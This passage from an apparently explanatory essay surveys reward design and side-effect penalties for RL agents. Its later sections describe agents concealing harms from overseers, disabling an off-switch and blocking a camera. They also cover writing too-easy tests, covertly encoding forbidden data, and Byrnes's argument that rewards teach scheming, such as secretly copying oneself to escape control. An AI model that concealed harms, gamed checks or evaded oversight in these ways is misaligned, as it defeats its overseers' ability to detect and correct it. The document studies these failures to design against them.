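$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^E(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_k}\!\left[Q^E(s,a')\right]}{\alpha}\right).$$

Each step makes the policy more likely to choose actions that the expert values, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. These steps produce a series of policies, from the weak one up to the expert. The reward function under test then ranks the same policies by their returns on sampled trajectories. The final score, PPAC, is the average rank correlation between the two orders. With five policies, a reward function that swaps two neighbouring policies scores 0.9.

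Wang and colleagues tested five reward functions on a grid task with a locked door and on HalfCheetah. Two of the functions added a small or large bonus for an unrelated goal.

| Reward function | Grid, PPAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
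| Constant (grid) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was 1 for the first four functions in both tasks. This was a weak test, because the comparisons came from only one good policy and one mediocre policy, and any function that preferred the good one scored 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a varied set of trajectories, which should separate the functions better. STARC did badly even though it had access to the true reward. On HalfCheetah, it estimated that the function with the small bonus was closer to the true reward than the shaped copy was, although the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward.

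PPAC's theoretical support is weaker than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues prove that each policy in the series improves on the last if the method has the expert's exact values. But the Bellman equation can be rearranged as

$$r(s,a) = Q^E(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^E(s',a')\right],$$

so anyone who knew those values and the transition probabilities could calculate the true reward. Demonstrations are compatible with many reward functions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so they must also be compatible with many sets of values. A wrong set may still lead from the weak policy to the expert, but it need not put the policies in between in the right order.

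The experiments also don't cover the engineer's case. Researchers wrote all five functions by hand or generated them without data, so none had the scattered errors of a trained network. Wang and colleagues add that a high score is meaningful only for the kinds of situation that the comparisons covered. If the owner compared trips only in a house without a vase, the formula gets the same score with or without the −5.

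## Penalties, constraints and side effects

If the engineer knows about the vase, the simplest precaution is to add a penalty of more than 2 for breaking it to the reward function. The robot loses 2 in reward by taking two extra steps to avoid the vase, so the threshold doesn't depend on the vase's price. The penalty has to exceed the reward lost by being careful in every house where the robot will work, and the engineer has seldom seen them all.

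### How large a penalty has to be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward the agent could gain. The engineer specifies the unsafe states, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Other states make a later accident unavoidable, as when the car is too close and too fast to stop. The method assumes that the accident follows within $H$ steps of reaching such a state.

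It then makes accidents permanent. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step from then on. Suppose the agent takes an action that dooms it. At best it collects the highest possible reward, $r_{\max}$, for $H$ steps before the accident, so its return is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If it takes a safe action, it can stay safe forever. Even with the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, at every step, that returns $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is always better if the first number is smaller than the second, which requires

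$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the penalty has to exceed about 0.11. A penalty this small is enough because the agent receives it at every step after the accident, for a discounted total of about 10.6, and earns nothing more. The delivery robot could not make up for a broken vase by handing over the parcel, because its trip would end when the vase broke. The required penalty grows quickly with $H$, to about 1.7 for 100 steps and 151 for 500.

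This derivation assumes that the agent knows the outcomes of its actions. To extend it to a learned world model, Thomas and colleagues require the model to predict a set of possible next states that always includes the real one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set, so it never overestimates an action's value. If at least one action still has a value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest value is safe. In unfamiliar places the set may have to be so broad that no action reaches that value, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also fails if the set leaves out what really happens, as when a model confidently predicts that a robot will roll through a glass door.

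The algorithm they tested, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, departs from this theory. It trains several world models and averages over their predictions, because using the worst prediction seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore. They also set $H$ to 10 because its true value is unknown. The theory covers only deterministic environments, and they left experiments with random ones for later.

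In the experiments, four simulated robots earned reward for moving forward. For three, falling over counted as an accident; for the fourth, touching the ground with its head did. The algorithm earned returns similar to or higher than those of four model-free methods for safe learning, with a fraction of their accidents. Without the penalty, it learned about as efficiently but had more accidents. Raising $C$ reduced accidents further but slowed learning. Accidents became rarer but did not stop, so the results support the penalty as a precaution more than they support the guarantee.

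### When a penalty is the wrong form

Suppose furniture in one house lengthens the long route to 12 steps, so its return is 10 − 12 = −2. The robot can also refuse the trip, for a return of 0.

| Vase penalty | Return on the short route | Best plan if the long route takes 6 steps | Best plan if it takes 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Short route | Short route |
| 3 | 3 | Long route | Short route |
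| 5 | 1 | Long route | Short route |
| 7 | −1 | Long route | Stay put |

A penalty of 5 for breaking the vase protects it in the first house. In the second house, the best plan is to break the vase, which gives a return of 1, compared with 0 for staying put and −2 for taking the long route. If a constraint forbids breaking the vase, the robot stays put there, however much reward it gives up. Which outcome is better depends on the owner, since someone waiting for medicine may well prefer a broken vase to a robot that stays put. Unlike an absolute constraint, a penalty can represent that trade-off.

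The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a limit $b$ to the usual description. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, write the agent's aim as

$$\max_{\pi} J^R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C(\pi) \le b,$$

where $J^R$ is the expected return and $J^C$ the expected total cost. If the cost is 1 for a broken vase, an owner who tolerates a 1% risk sets $b = 0.01$. Getting the same tolerance from a penalty took a value of 200, and only while the long route had 6 steps. In the house with the 12-step route, the alternative to the short route is a return of 0, so a robot with a penalty of 200 accepts any risk below 6 / 200, or 3%. The constraint still allows only 1%.

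But the limit applies to the average cost. A robot that is certain to break the vase on the short route can take that route on one trip in 100 and the 6-step route on the rest. Its expected cost is then 0.01 and its average return is 4.02, slightly more than it gets from always taking the 6-step route. An owner who finds this unacceptable needs a limit of 0 or a limit that applies to each trip.

A common way to solve the constrained problem turns it back into a penalty:

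$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J^C(\pi) - b\right).$$

The Lagrangian multiplier $\lambda$ is a penalty that training adjusts. It rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. With a limit of 0, $\lambda$ would have to rise above 2 in the first house and above 6 in the second, but the engineer doesn't have to calculate either number because training makes the adjustment. For $\lambda$ to rise, the agent must exceed the limit in real or imagined experience.

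### Predicting cost as well as reward

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3 with a cost model, which predicts the cost of each imagined state, and a second value function, which estimates future cost. One version plans at every decision by sampling 500 action sequences of 15 steps each and scaling up the predicted cost of each sequence to a whole episode. If too few sequences stay within the cost limit, the planner ranks all of them by cost and ignores reward. Once enough do, it discards the others and ranks the rest by reward. If breaking the vase counted as a cost over the limit, the planner would then discard the short route before comparing returns. Another version uses imagined rollouts to train a policy with a Lagrangian penalty, which makes each decision faster.

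The team wanted a cost of 0 but set the limit at 2 for tasks with camera images. Because the planner applies the limit to predicted costs, prediction errors make the constraint less exact. The cost model predicts a small positive cost even in completely safe states, so with a limit of 0 the planner might find no acceptable plan.

On five camera-based tasks, simulated robots had to reach targets, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards, which in some tasks can include vases. The version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained agent with a world model, at 94.3% less cost. LAMBDA's original limit was 25, and Huang and colleagues lowered it to 2 for the comparison. On two driving tasks they compared SafeDreamer with ordinary DreamerV3, which ignores cost:

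| | DreamerV3, return | SafeDreamer, return | DreamerV3, cost | SafeDreamer, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.36 | 0.43 |

Caution reduced the return by 1.5% in Car-Racing, where the cost counts steps on which a wheel skids, and by 21% in FormulaOne, where the car has to avoid barriers and fences.

When Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct images, the cost did not fall. This fits the earlier worry that a latent state may omit the vase. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost model seemed to help. The team suspects this is because such steps are rare in the data, the same problem that caused a learned reward model to miss the broken vase.

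Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, would call the Lagrangian penalty a soft constraint, because it encourages safe behaviour without guaranteeing it. A hard constraint changes an unsafe action before the agent can take it. One way to do this is with a control barrier function $h$, which measures the remaining safety margin. Suppose $h$ is the robot's distance from the vase minus 20 cm. A simple filter requires

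$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot with a margin of 1 m may approach at up to 1 m per second, and one with a margin of 10 cm at up to 10 cm per second. At a margin of 0 it may not come any closer. If the planner picks an action that breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest action that obeys it.

With the filter, a robot that starts at least 20 cm from the vase stays at least that far away, provided the filter's model of the robot's movement is correct. Guerrier and colleagues point out that basic versions of the method need prior knowledge of both the robot and its surroundings, and that a suitable $h$ can be hard to write. The method also requires someone to identify the vase as something to avoid.

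### Harms nobody listed

The owner also has lamps, curtains and a sleeping cat, and no engineer will list everything. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore look for a penalty on disruption in general. Some disruption is necessary, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A constraint against every irreversible change would forbid the omelette, so they prefer a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

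$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the real state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight.

An obvious choice for $d$ is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so after the first vase the robot has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability instead counts everything that the agent can no longer reach:

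$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\left(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\right).$$

$R(s;x)$ is the reachability of state $x$ from state $s$. The undiscounted version is the probability that the agent reaches $x$ if it tries to, and the discounted version also decreases with the number of steps needed to get there.

Suppose the robot's state records which of ten places it is in and whether the vase is intact, which makes 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20, including the 10 in which it is broken. After breaking it, the robot can reach only those 10, so $d_{RR} = 0.5$. Without discounting, moving around incurs no penalty, because the robot can always go back. If the penalty applies once, at the step that breaks the vase, any $\beta$ above 4 makes the robot take the longer route without a specific rule about vases.

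That calculation ignores the parcel, whose delivery is also irreversible. Recording whether the robot still has the parcel doubles the number of states to 40. On the long route, delivery makes half of them unreachable, for a total deviation of 0.5. On the short route, breaking the vase makes half unreachable and delivery makes half of the rest unreachable, for a total of 0.75. The routes now return $4 - 0.5\beta$ and $6 - 0.75\beta$. Below $\beta = 8$ the short route scores higher, and above 8 both returns are negative, so the robot stays put. No value of $\beta$ makes the long route the best plan. If the designer raises the delivery reward to 20, the long route is best for any $\beta$ between 8 and 28. The omelette argument holds only if the reward for the task exceeds the penalty for the task's own irreversible effects.

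Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others and suggest adding weights, which might come from human feedback. They also say the exact measure is impractical beyond small grids. It compares every pair of states, so the robot's 40 states require 1,600 comparisons and a million states would require a trillion.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline matters as much as the measure, because a poor one can give the agent a reason to do harm. The starting state is a natural choice, but it can lead to the agent being penalized for changes it didn't cause. In one of the team's gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent with a starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone, so the penalty caused the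 interference in this case.

Another option is to compare the real state with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

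The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing *on the current step*. The agent receives a penalty for each effect only once, when it causes the effect, so it has no later penalty to avoid by offsetting it. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase, so the agent receives no penalty. To catch such delayed effects, the agent can use a world model to simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, then compare the outcomes.

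The table shows the results for relative reachability with discounting.

| Test | Harmful behaviour | Starting state | Never acting | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes a person's food off the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Rescues a vase, then puts it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | Passes | Passes | Passes |

For each test, the team tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that counts the harm. The results show that a suitable weight exists, but not that a designer could find it without knowing what the harm is. The agent also had a perfect simulator for the effects of doing nothing.

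Even the stepwise baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then face no penalty for spilling coffee on the seat, since that is harmless compared with a crash. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that an agent that compares its actions with inaction may rate letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive choice. "Follow the road" would be a better baseline, but then someone has to define a sensible default for every task.

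### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with attainable rewards. They expect designers to make mistakes and correct them, which is no use if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected reward function values. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random, and the agent learns a value function $Q_i$ for each. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the reward becomes

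$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could do on a set of auxiliary reward functions, compared with doing nothing. Suppose there are three such functions, with values of 10, 6 and 4 if a robot does nothing and 10, 3 and 2 if it breaks a vase. The changes add up to 5 and the values for doing nothing to 20, so the penalty for breaking the vase is $0.25\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The method assumes that a broken vase interferes with many goals, probably including the owner's real one. Unlike worst-case planning over candidate rewards, it does not need the owner's real goal to be among the functions it uses.

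The formula penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. A switched-off agent can't pursue any of these goals, so disabling the off-switch preserves that ability. Penalising gains discourages the agent from disabling the switch, which a penalty on losses alone would not do. Krakovna and colleagues object that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making changes that people want.

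In five small gridworlds, a planning agent with the attainable utility penalty avoided every side effect and completed every task except the one in the off-switch test. In that test it left the switch alone and did not finish, which was the best outcome. Turner and colleagues also tested relative reachability, using the never-acting baseline and penalising only losses, and it failed the offsetting and off-switch tests. They expect it would pass all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on any change, so the comparison is stronger evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility.

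A model-free version failed the off-switch test because it compared values only one step ahead. The agent has two steps in which it can disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first, each $Q_i$ is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch on the second, so waiting seems to lose almost nothing. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step spent switched on and $\gamma = 0.996$, the measured change is 1, while the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The planning agent avoided this error because it used its model to simulate doing nothing for several steps.

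The planning agents had perfect world models and looked 9 steps ahead. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) objects more broadly that a general measure of side effects is hard to define and that researchers had mostly tested such measures in simple grids.

### Tests in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife for larger tests. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. The agent earns reward for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Nearby green patterns have no effect on the reward, but a careless move can destroy them, and the damage can spread. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. Designers are not allowed to use that score in training, because the agent could learn to protect only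 green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary reward. This reward was the output of a network they trained on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress each observation into one number. The table compares their agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

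| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results are encouraging for a penalty based on one number that nobody chose with green cells in mind, but they are uneven. The team tuned the method only on the easy levels, and in a second experiment on the same task, the same settings left just over half the side effects, compared with 28% in the first. All scores come from levels the agents had trained on. A cruder penalty, for any change from the starting board, protected more green cells than the new method in two of the tasks. Where new cells grew at random, the agent trained with this cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

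This experiment used model-free agents, so it does not test whether a planner could find a way around the penalty. A planner also could not detect damage that leaves its auxiliary values unchanged. If the robot's latent state omits the vase, breaking the vase does not change any $Q_i$, and the penalty is 0.

The designer still has to choose the weight $\lambda$. In the gridworlds, the reward for finishing was 1, and finishing ended every auxiliary goal, so for any $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never finished. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and larger values made it stop moving. A designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but this doesn't guarantee that the weight is still high enough to prevent harm.

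Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, suggest adjusting the weight during use:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the owner will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one harmful action raises the weight as much as 99 harmless ones lower it. The long-run rate of harm then settles at or below $\alpha$ if a high enough weight prevents harm. The designer no longer has to anticipate harms such as breaking the vase, but someone has to detect them when they happen.

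## Reward functions for agents that can plan around their overseers

Overman and Bayati's rule raises the penalty only after someone detects a harm, so a capable planner can keep the penalty low by hiding the harm. Suppose the delivery robot's owner subtracts 5 when they find a broken vase, and the robot can sweep the pieces under a rug in one extra step. If the owner never looks there, the short route with sweeping returns 10 − 5 = 5 after step costs, while the long route returns 4 and the short route with the pieces left in view returns 1.

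A larger penalty helps only up to a point. If the owner finds the pieces with probability $p$ and subtracts $c$, hiding them returns $5 - cp$, so it beats the long route whenever $p < 1/c$. With a penalty of 5, hiding is the better choice if the chance of discovery is below 20%. With a penalty of 100, the chance has to be below 1%, which a more capable robot might manage.

### LeCun's cost module

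Yann LeCun thinks a well-designed agent can be both capable and controllable. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketches an agent that plans with a world model and tries to minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost computes the agent's immediate "discomfort", for example from damage to itself or from breaking a hard-coded rule of behaviour. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so it serves as a value function.

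Each part can contain several terms. With weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{t} C(s_t), \qquad C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s),$$

where the $IC_i$ are intrinsic costs and the $TC_j$ are the critic's predictions. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) described all these terms as differentiable, which lets a planner calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost.

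In LeCun's design, people write the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. He keeps it fixed because an agent that could learn or modify it might drift towards bad behaviour. He later called the safety terms guardrails, which the planner must satisfy while it pursues its task. In 2025 he named empathy and submission to humans as two of these guardrails.

Whether a guardrail enters the planner as a cost or as a constraint, it has to detect a broken vase in a predicted state. The world model keeps learning, and if retraining changes how the latent state represents vases, a fixed rule may no longer detect broken ones. In LeCun's paper, another module, the configurator, can also modulate the intrinsic cost for different tasks, so even fixed terms may not give the agent fixed priorities.

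LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems of this general kind. He describes world models that predict what happens next and use those predictions to choose the best actions in Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). The company says its systems will be "controllable and safe", as The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents with rogue AI agents were "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside badly designed sandboxes.

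Better sandboxes would have helped, but an agent that does what people asked and still attacks another company's computers also has an incomplete objective. Those agents did not use LeCun's architecture, so the incidents do not test his cost module.

### What to write in the cost module

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts much of the architecture but objects to the few sentences about what the intrinsic cost should contain. LeCun's examples include hunger, pain and curiosity. Hunger, such as a dislike of a low battery, gives an agent a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging, and pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to want control over its situation. Removing all three would not solve the problem, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from having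 more resources and staying switched on.

LeCun's paper also mentions social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise and disliking their pain. It doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would rate frames of video from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby human is happy or in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module.

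That would turn the designed cost into a frozen reward model, with the weakness Ibarz and colleagues found on Atari. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin while they thank it. The network might rate this scene as nearly perfect, since the people are close by, apparently happy and praising the agent. An agent could also edit videos until some odd texture produced an even better score.

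The critic adds another source of error, because an inventive planner will search through plans far outside the critic's experience, and the critic may underestimate their cost. LeCun's differentiable costs could make this search more efficient, since the planner can follow the gradient of the cost function towards its errors.

Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have had a different method in mind. He also says it doesn't follow directly that the agent would *want* the heroin scene, just as most people don't seek out heroin. His objection reveals serious gaps in one plausible version of the cost module but doesn't rule out a better one. Byrnes replies that nobody has yet written an intrinsic cost and given a strong argument that a highly capable agent would be safe under it, and that this question should come before the rest of the design.

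### How a reward could teach concealment

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) later extended the objection to almost every reward function in the literature. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions or the state of the world. These include formulas that score an outcome and reward models trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. By scheming, he means that an agent acts cooperatively while secretly looking for chances to escape control or do great harm.

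1. Overseers try to penalise an agent for breaking rules, but they can penalise only the violations they detect.
2. They will miss some, especially borderline cases, and the agent keeps whatever reward it gained.
3. Training therefore rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently, and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently.
4. A capable agent learns the second policy, because it predicts reward better.
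5. An agent with foresight applies the lesson to plans it has never tried. For example, it might secretly send a copy of itself to the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power and help it with almost any goal.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner searches nine of the ten rooms after every trip and never searches the tenth. A robot that can't tell the rooms apart expects a return of 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 from breaking the vase and hiding the pieces, so it learns to take the long route for a return of 4. A more capable robot with the same reward function can tell the rooms apart. It learns to take the long route in the nine searched rooms, but to break the vase and hide the pieces in the tenth for a return of 5.

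The last step is much less certain. Byrnes compares the agent to a child who enjoys climbing trees and then wants to go to outer space, though nobody has ever rewarded the child for space travel. The analogy makes the step plausible, but an agent that commits small hidden violations might learn only about violations of that kind. Byrnes says his basic case isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy with the highest reward. He also limits his conclusion to what the agent would do if it were sure of getting away with it, and other safeguards might prevent it from ever being sure.

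### Replies to the argument

An obvious response is to give the agent a fake opportunity to break the rules, called a honeypot, and penalise it for taking the bait. Byrnes thinks this teaches the agent which opportunities are fake. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times but still boards the bus when the guards are gone and the gate is open. In the example above, catching the robot in one room raises its estimate of $p$ for that room but leaves the value of an undetected short route at 5.

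The comparison with a prisoner is partly circular, however. The prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, while a new agent has no such desire. If honeypots caught nearly all its early violations, it might never learn that violations can increase its reward. This objection depends on catching violations before the agent can recognise a honeypot.

Some researchers place more hope in overseers that improve along with the agent, for example with help from other AI systems. Byrnes first objected that these assistants would never be perfect. A commenter replied that they only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and complained that Byrnes assumed the dangerous system would have flawless capabilities but its overseers would not. Byrnes accepted part of this criticism and revised the post.

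The vase example supports the commenter on one point. With a penalty of 5, the robot never gains by hiding the pieces if the owner has at least a 20% chance of finding them in every room the robot can choose. But an owner who searches only nine rooms out of ten would find 90% of randomly hidden pieces and still miss those hidden by a robot that looks for the unsearched room. An assistant would have to search for such gaps about as well as the robot does.

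Training may favour the simple rule "follow the rules" over a rule with an exception, but Byrnes replies that agents already learn exceptions when these help to predict reward. For example, a value function such as MuZero's can learn that ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. *Physics of RL* gives this reply some mathematical support with a toy model in which training can select reasoning that aims at reward itself. Such reasoning can come to dominate even if it is very unlikely at first, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. The required diversity grows by about the same factor with each tenfold cut in the starting probability. The model doesn't show whether real systems meet this requirement.

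The commenter who defended imperfect assistants also points out that training rewards an agent only for results within some period, so the agent should have reason to seek power only if the benefits arrive in time. This is a substantial objection for existing agents. Dreamer 4, for example, uses a discount factor of 0.997, which reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to about 5% of its value. Byrnes answers that people plan decades ahead, and that his ten-year-old has a career plan longer than the child's life so far. Future agents might plan in the same way, but this is a prediction about algorithms that nobody has invented.

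Language models are the most familiar counterexample, since training on human feedback hasn't obviously given them the goal of seizing power. Byrnes attributes this to the weakness of that training, which makes models more polite and on topic but gives them few new abilities. He is more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which has already produced models that lie and cheat. He acknowledges that obvious lies are not evidence of scheming, because developers can see them and train them away.

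A reward function could also penalize plans for uncertainty in their estimated reward. One commenter suggests subtracting five standard deviations from each estimate, so a plan with an estimated reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 would score 0 until the agent had found a safe way to learn more. Byrnes is concerned that penalties on unfamiliar plans also block good new ideas, and the commenter's version addresses this by letting the agent investigate. It helps less with concealment that has worked many times in training, because the reward function then has plenty of data on hidden breakages, all of it showing a high reward, and its estimates are wrong but have low uncertainty.

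### Rewards that depend on thoughts

If the problem is that the reward depends only on behaviour, it could also depend on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, offers human social drives as evidence that this is possible. Suppose a powerful being offers you a bubble tea in return for destroying a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever find out. Most people would refuse. Byrnes argues that thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad in itself, which deters people even when nobody would know what they had done.

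His proposed mechanism starts with simple detectors for faces, voices and touch. When these detect a person, the brain trains a second detector to recognise signs of people in its own thoughts. When nobody is present, training stops but the second detector keeps working. It can therefore respond to the idea of an absent friend in pain, and the brain doesn't gradually learn that hurting absent friends is harmless.

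An engineer might copy this by training a detector on the robot's internal states while the owner watches it near vases, then freezing the detector and applying it to every plan. A plan to break a vase and hide the pieces under a rug would score badly because of its content, whether or not anyone would look there. The penalty should apply only to the plan the robot adopts, since a planner has to consider bad plans to reject them.

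A reward that depends on the agent's internal states moves the problem of detection inside the agent. A reader of Byrnes's argument objects that the agent could learn to produce the internal signs of sincerity, so this reward would also amount to "follow the rules unless you can get away with it." Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks curiosity, which already rewards something inside the agent, makes the alignment problem harder.

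Byrnes also considers agents that judge a plan by its course as well as its result. He describes an AI that scores each plan on whether it produces many paperclips and on whether humans remain in control throughout. A score for the final state alone can't express the second condition, because an agent could disempower people now and hand control back later. He connects this way of judging plans with pride, a reward people feel for acting in a way their friends would admire, even when the friends are absent. A planner that evaluates whole imagined plans could score them on human control if it had a reliable concept of human control.

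With any of these rewards, the designer must still decide how closely the agent's motives should follow it. In Byrnes's terms, training over-sculpts the agent's desires if it fits them to the reward function so closely that they include the function's errors. The robot then learns that a hidden breakage is fine. Under-sculpting means stopping or limiting this training, so that earlier motives persist. If the owner stops the training while every vase stands in the same corridor, the robot may have learned to avoid the corridor rather than to avoid breaking vases, in which case it will break the first vase it meets elsewhere.

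Human motives show both the benefit and the risk of a learned value function that doesn't closely match the reward function. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their reward system would respond strongly to it. Here the learned value function outweighs the reward function, which is good for the person but would alarm an engineer who relied on the reward function to control an agent. Byrnes thinks switching off learning after a set time is too crude and says he has no elegant solution.

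These proposals are hypotheses, and Byrnes reports no experiments in which an agent trained on such a reward behaved better. He does not have a finished reward function to test, and his account of the brain circuits is tentative. Human kindness is also an uneven precedent, since people have selfish drives that sometimes override the kind ones. A copied drive might also be directed at the wrong target, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but none for humans.

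Some critics doubt that any single number can stay safe when a powerful agent optimises it hard enough. They regard the reward function as one part of a design that also needs limits on the environment, ways to inspect the agent's reasoning, and perhaps several separate objectives. The theorem on hackable rewards fits this view but does not prove it, since it shows only that wrong rankings exist. If the critics are right, limiting what an agent optimises may be more useful than continuing to improve the reward function. Researchers have tested two designs that limit it.

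### Approval one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer looks ahead and judges where the action is likely to lead, but later rewards do not flow back to it.

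After breaking the vase, the robot can spend one step sweeping up the pieces to avoid a penalty of 5 that evening. Ordinary training credits the sweeping with −1 + 5 = 4. Under MONA, the sweeping earns −1 plus the owner's approval, so the robot has no reason to learn it unless that approval exceeds 1. The owner doesn't have to recognise the trick for this to work, but an owner who mistakes it for tidying and gives it an approval of 2 would still teach it, because the robot gains 1 immediately.

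The approval must come from the overseer's own forecast. If the owner waits until evening and approves whatever scored well, the approval term reintroduces the later rewards, and the robot still learns to hide the pieces.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA removed that incentive by judging the tests when the model wrote them. In another, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. Ordinary training gave it an incentive to encode the nationality in the summary, and MONA did not. In the third, an agent in a small grid was supposed to push only one box into a hole but earned reward for each box. Ordinary training led it to block a camera so that it could push in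 more, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in only one.

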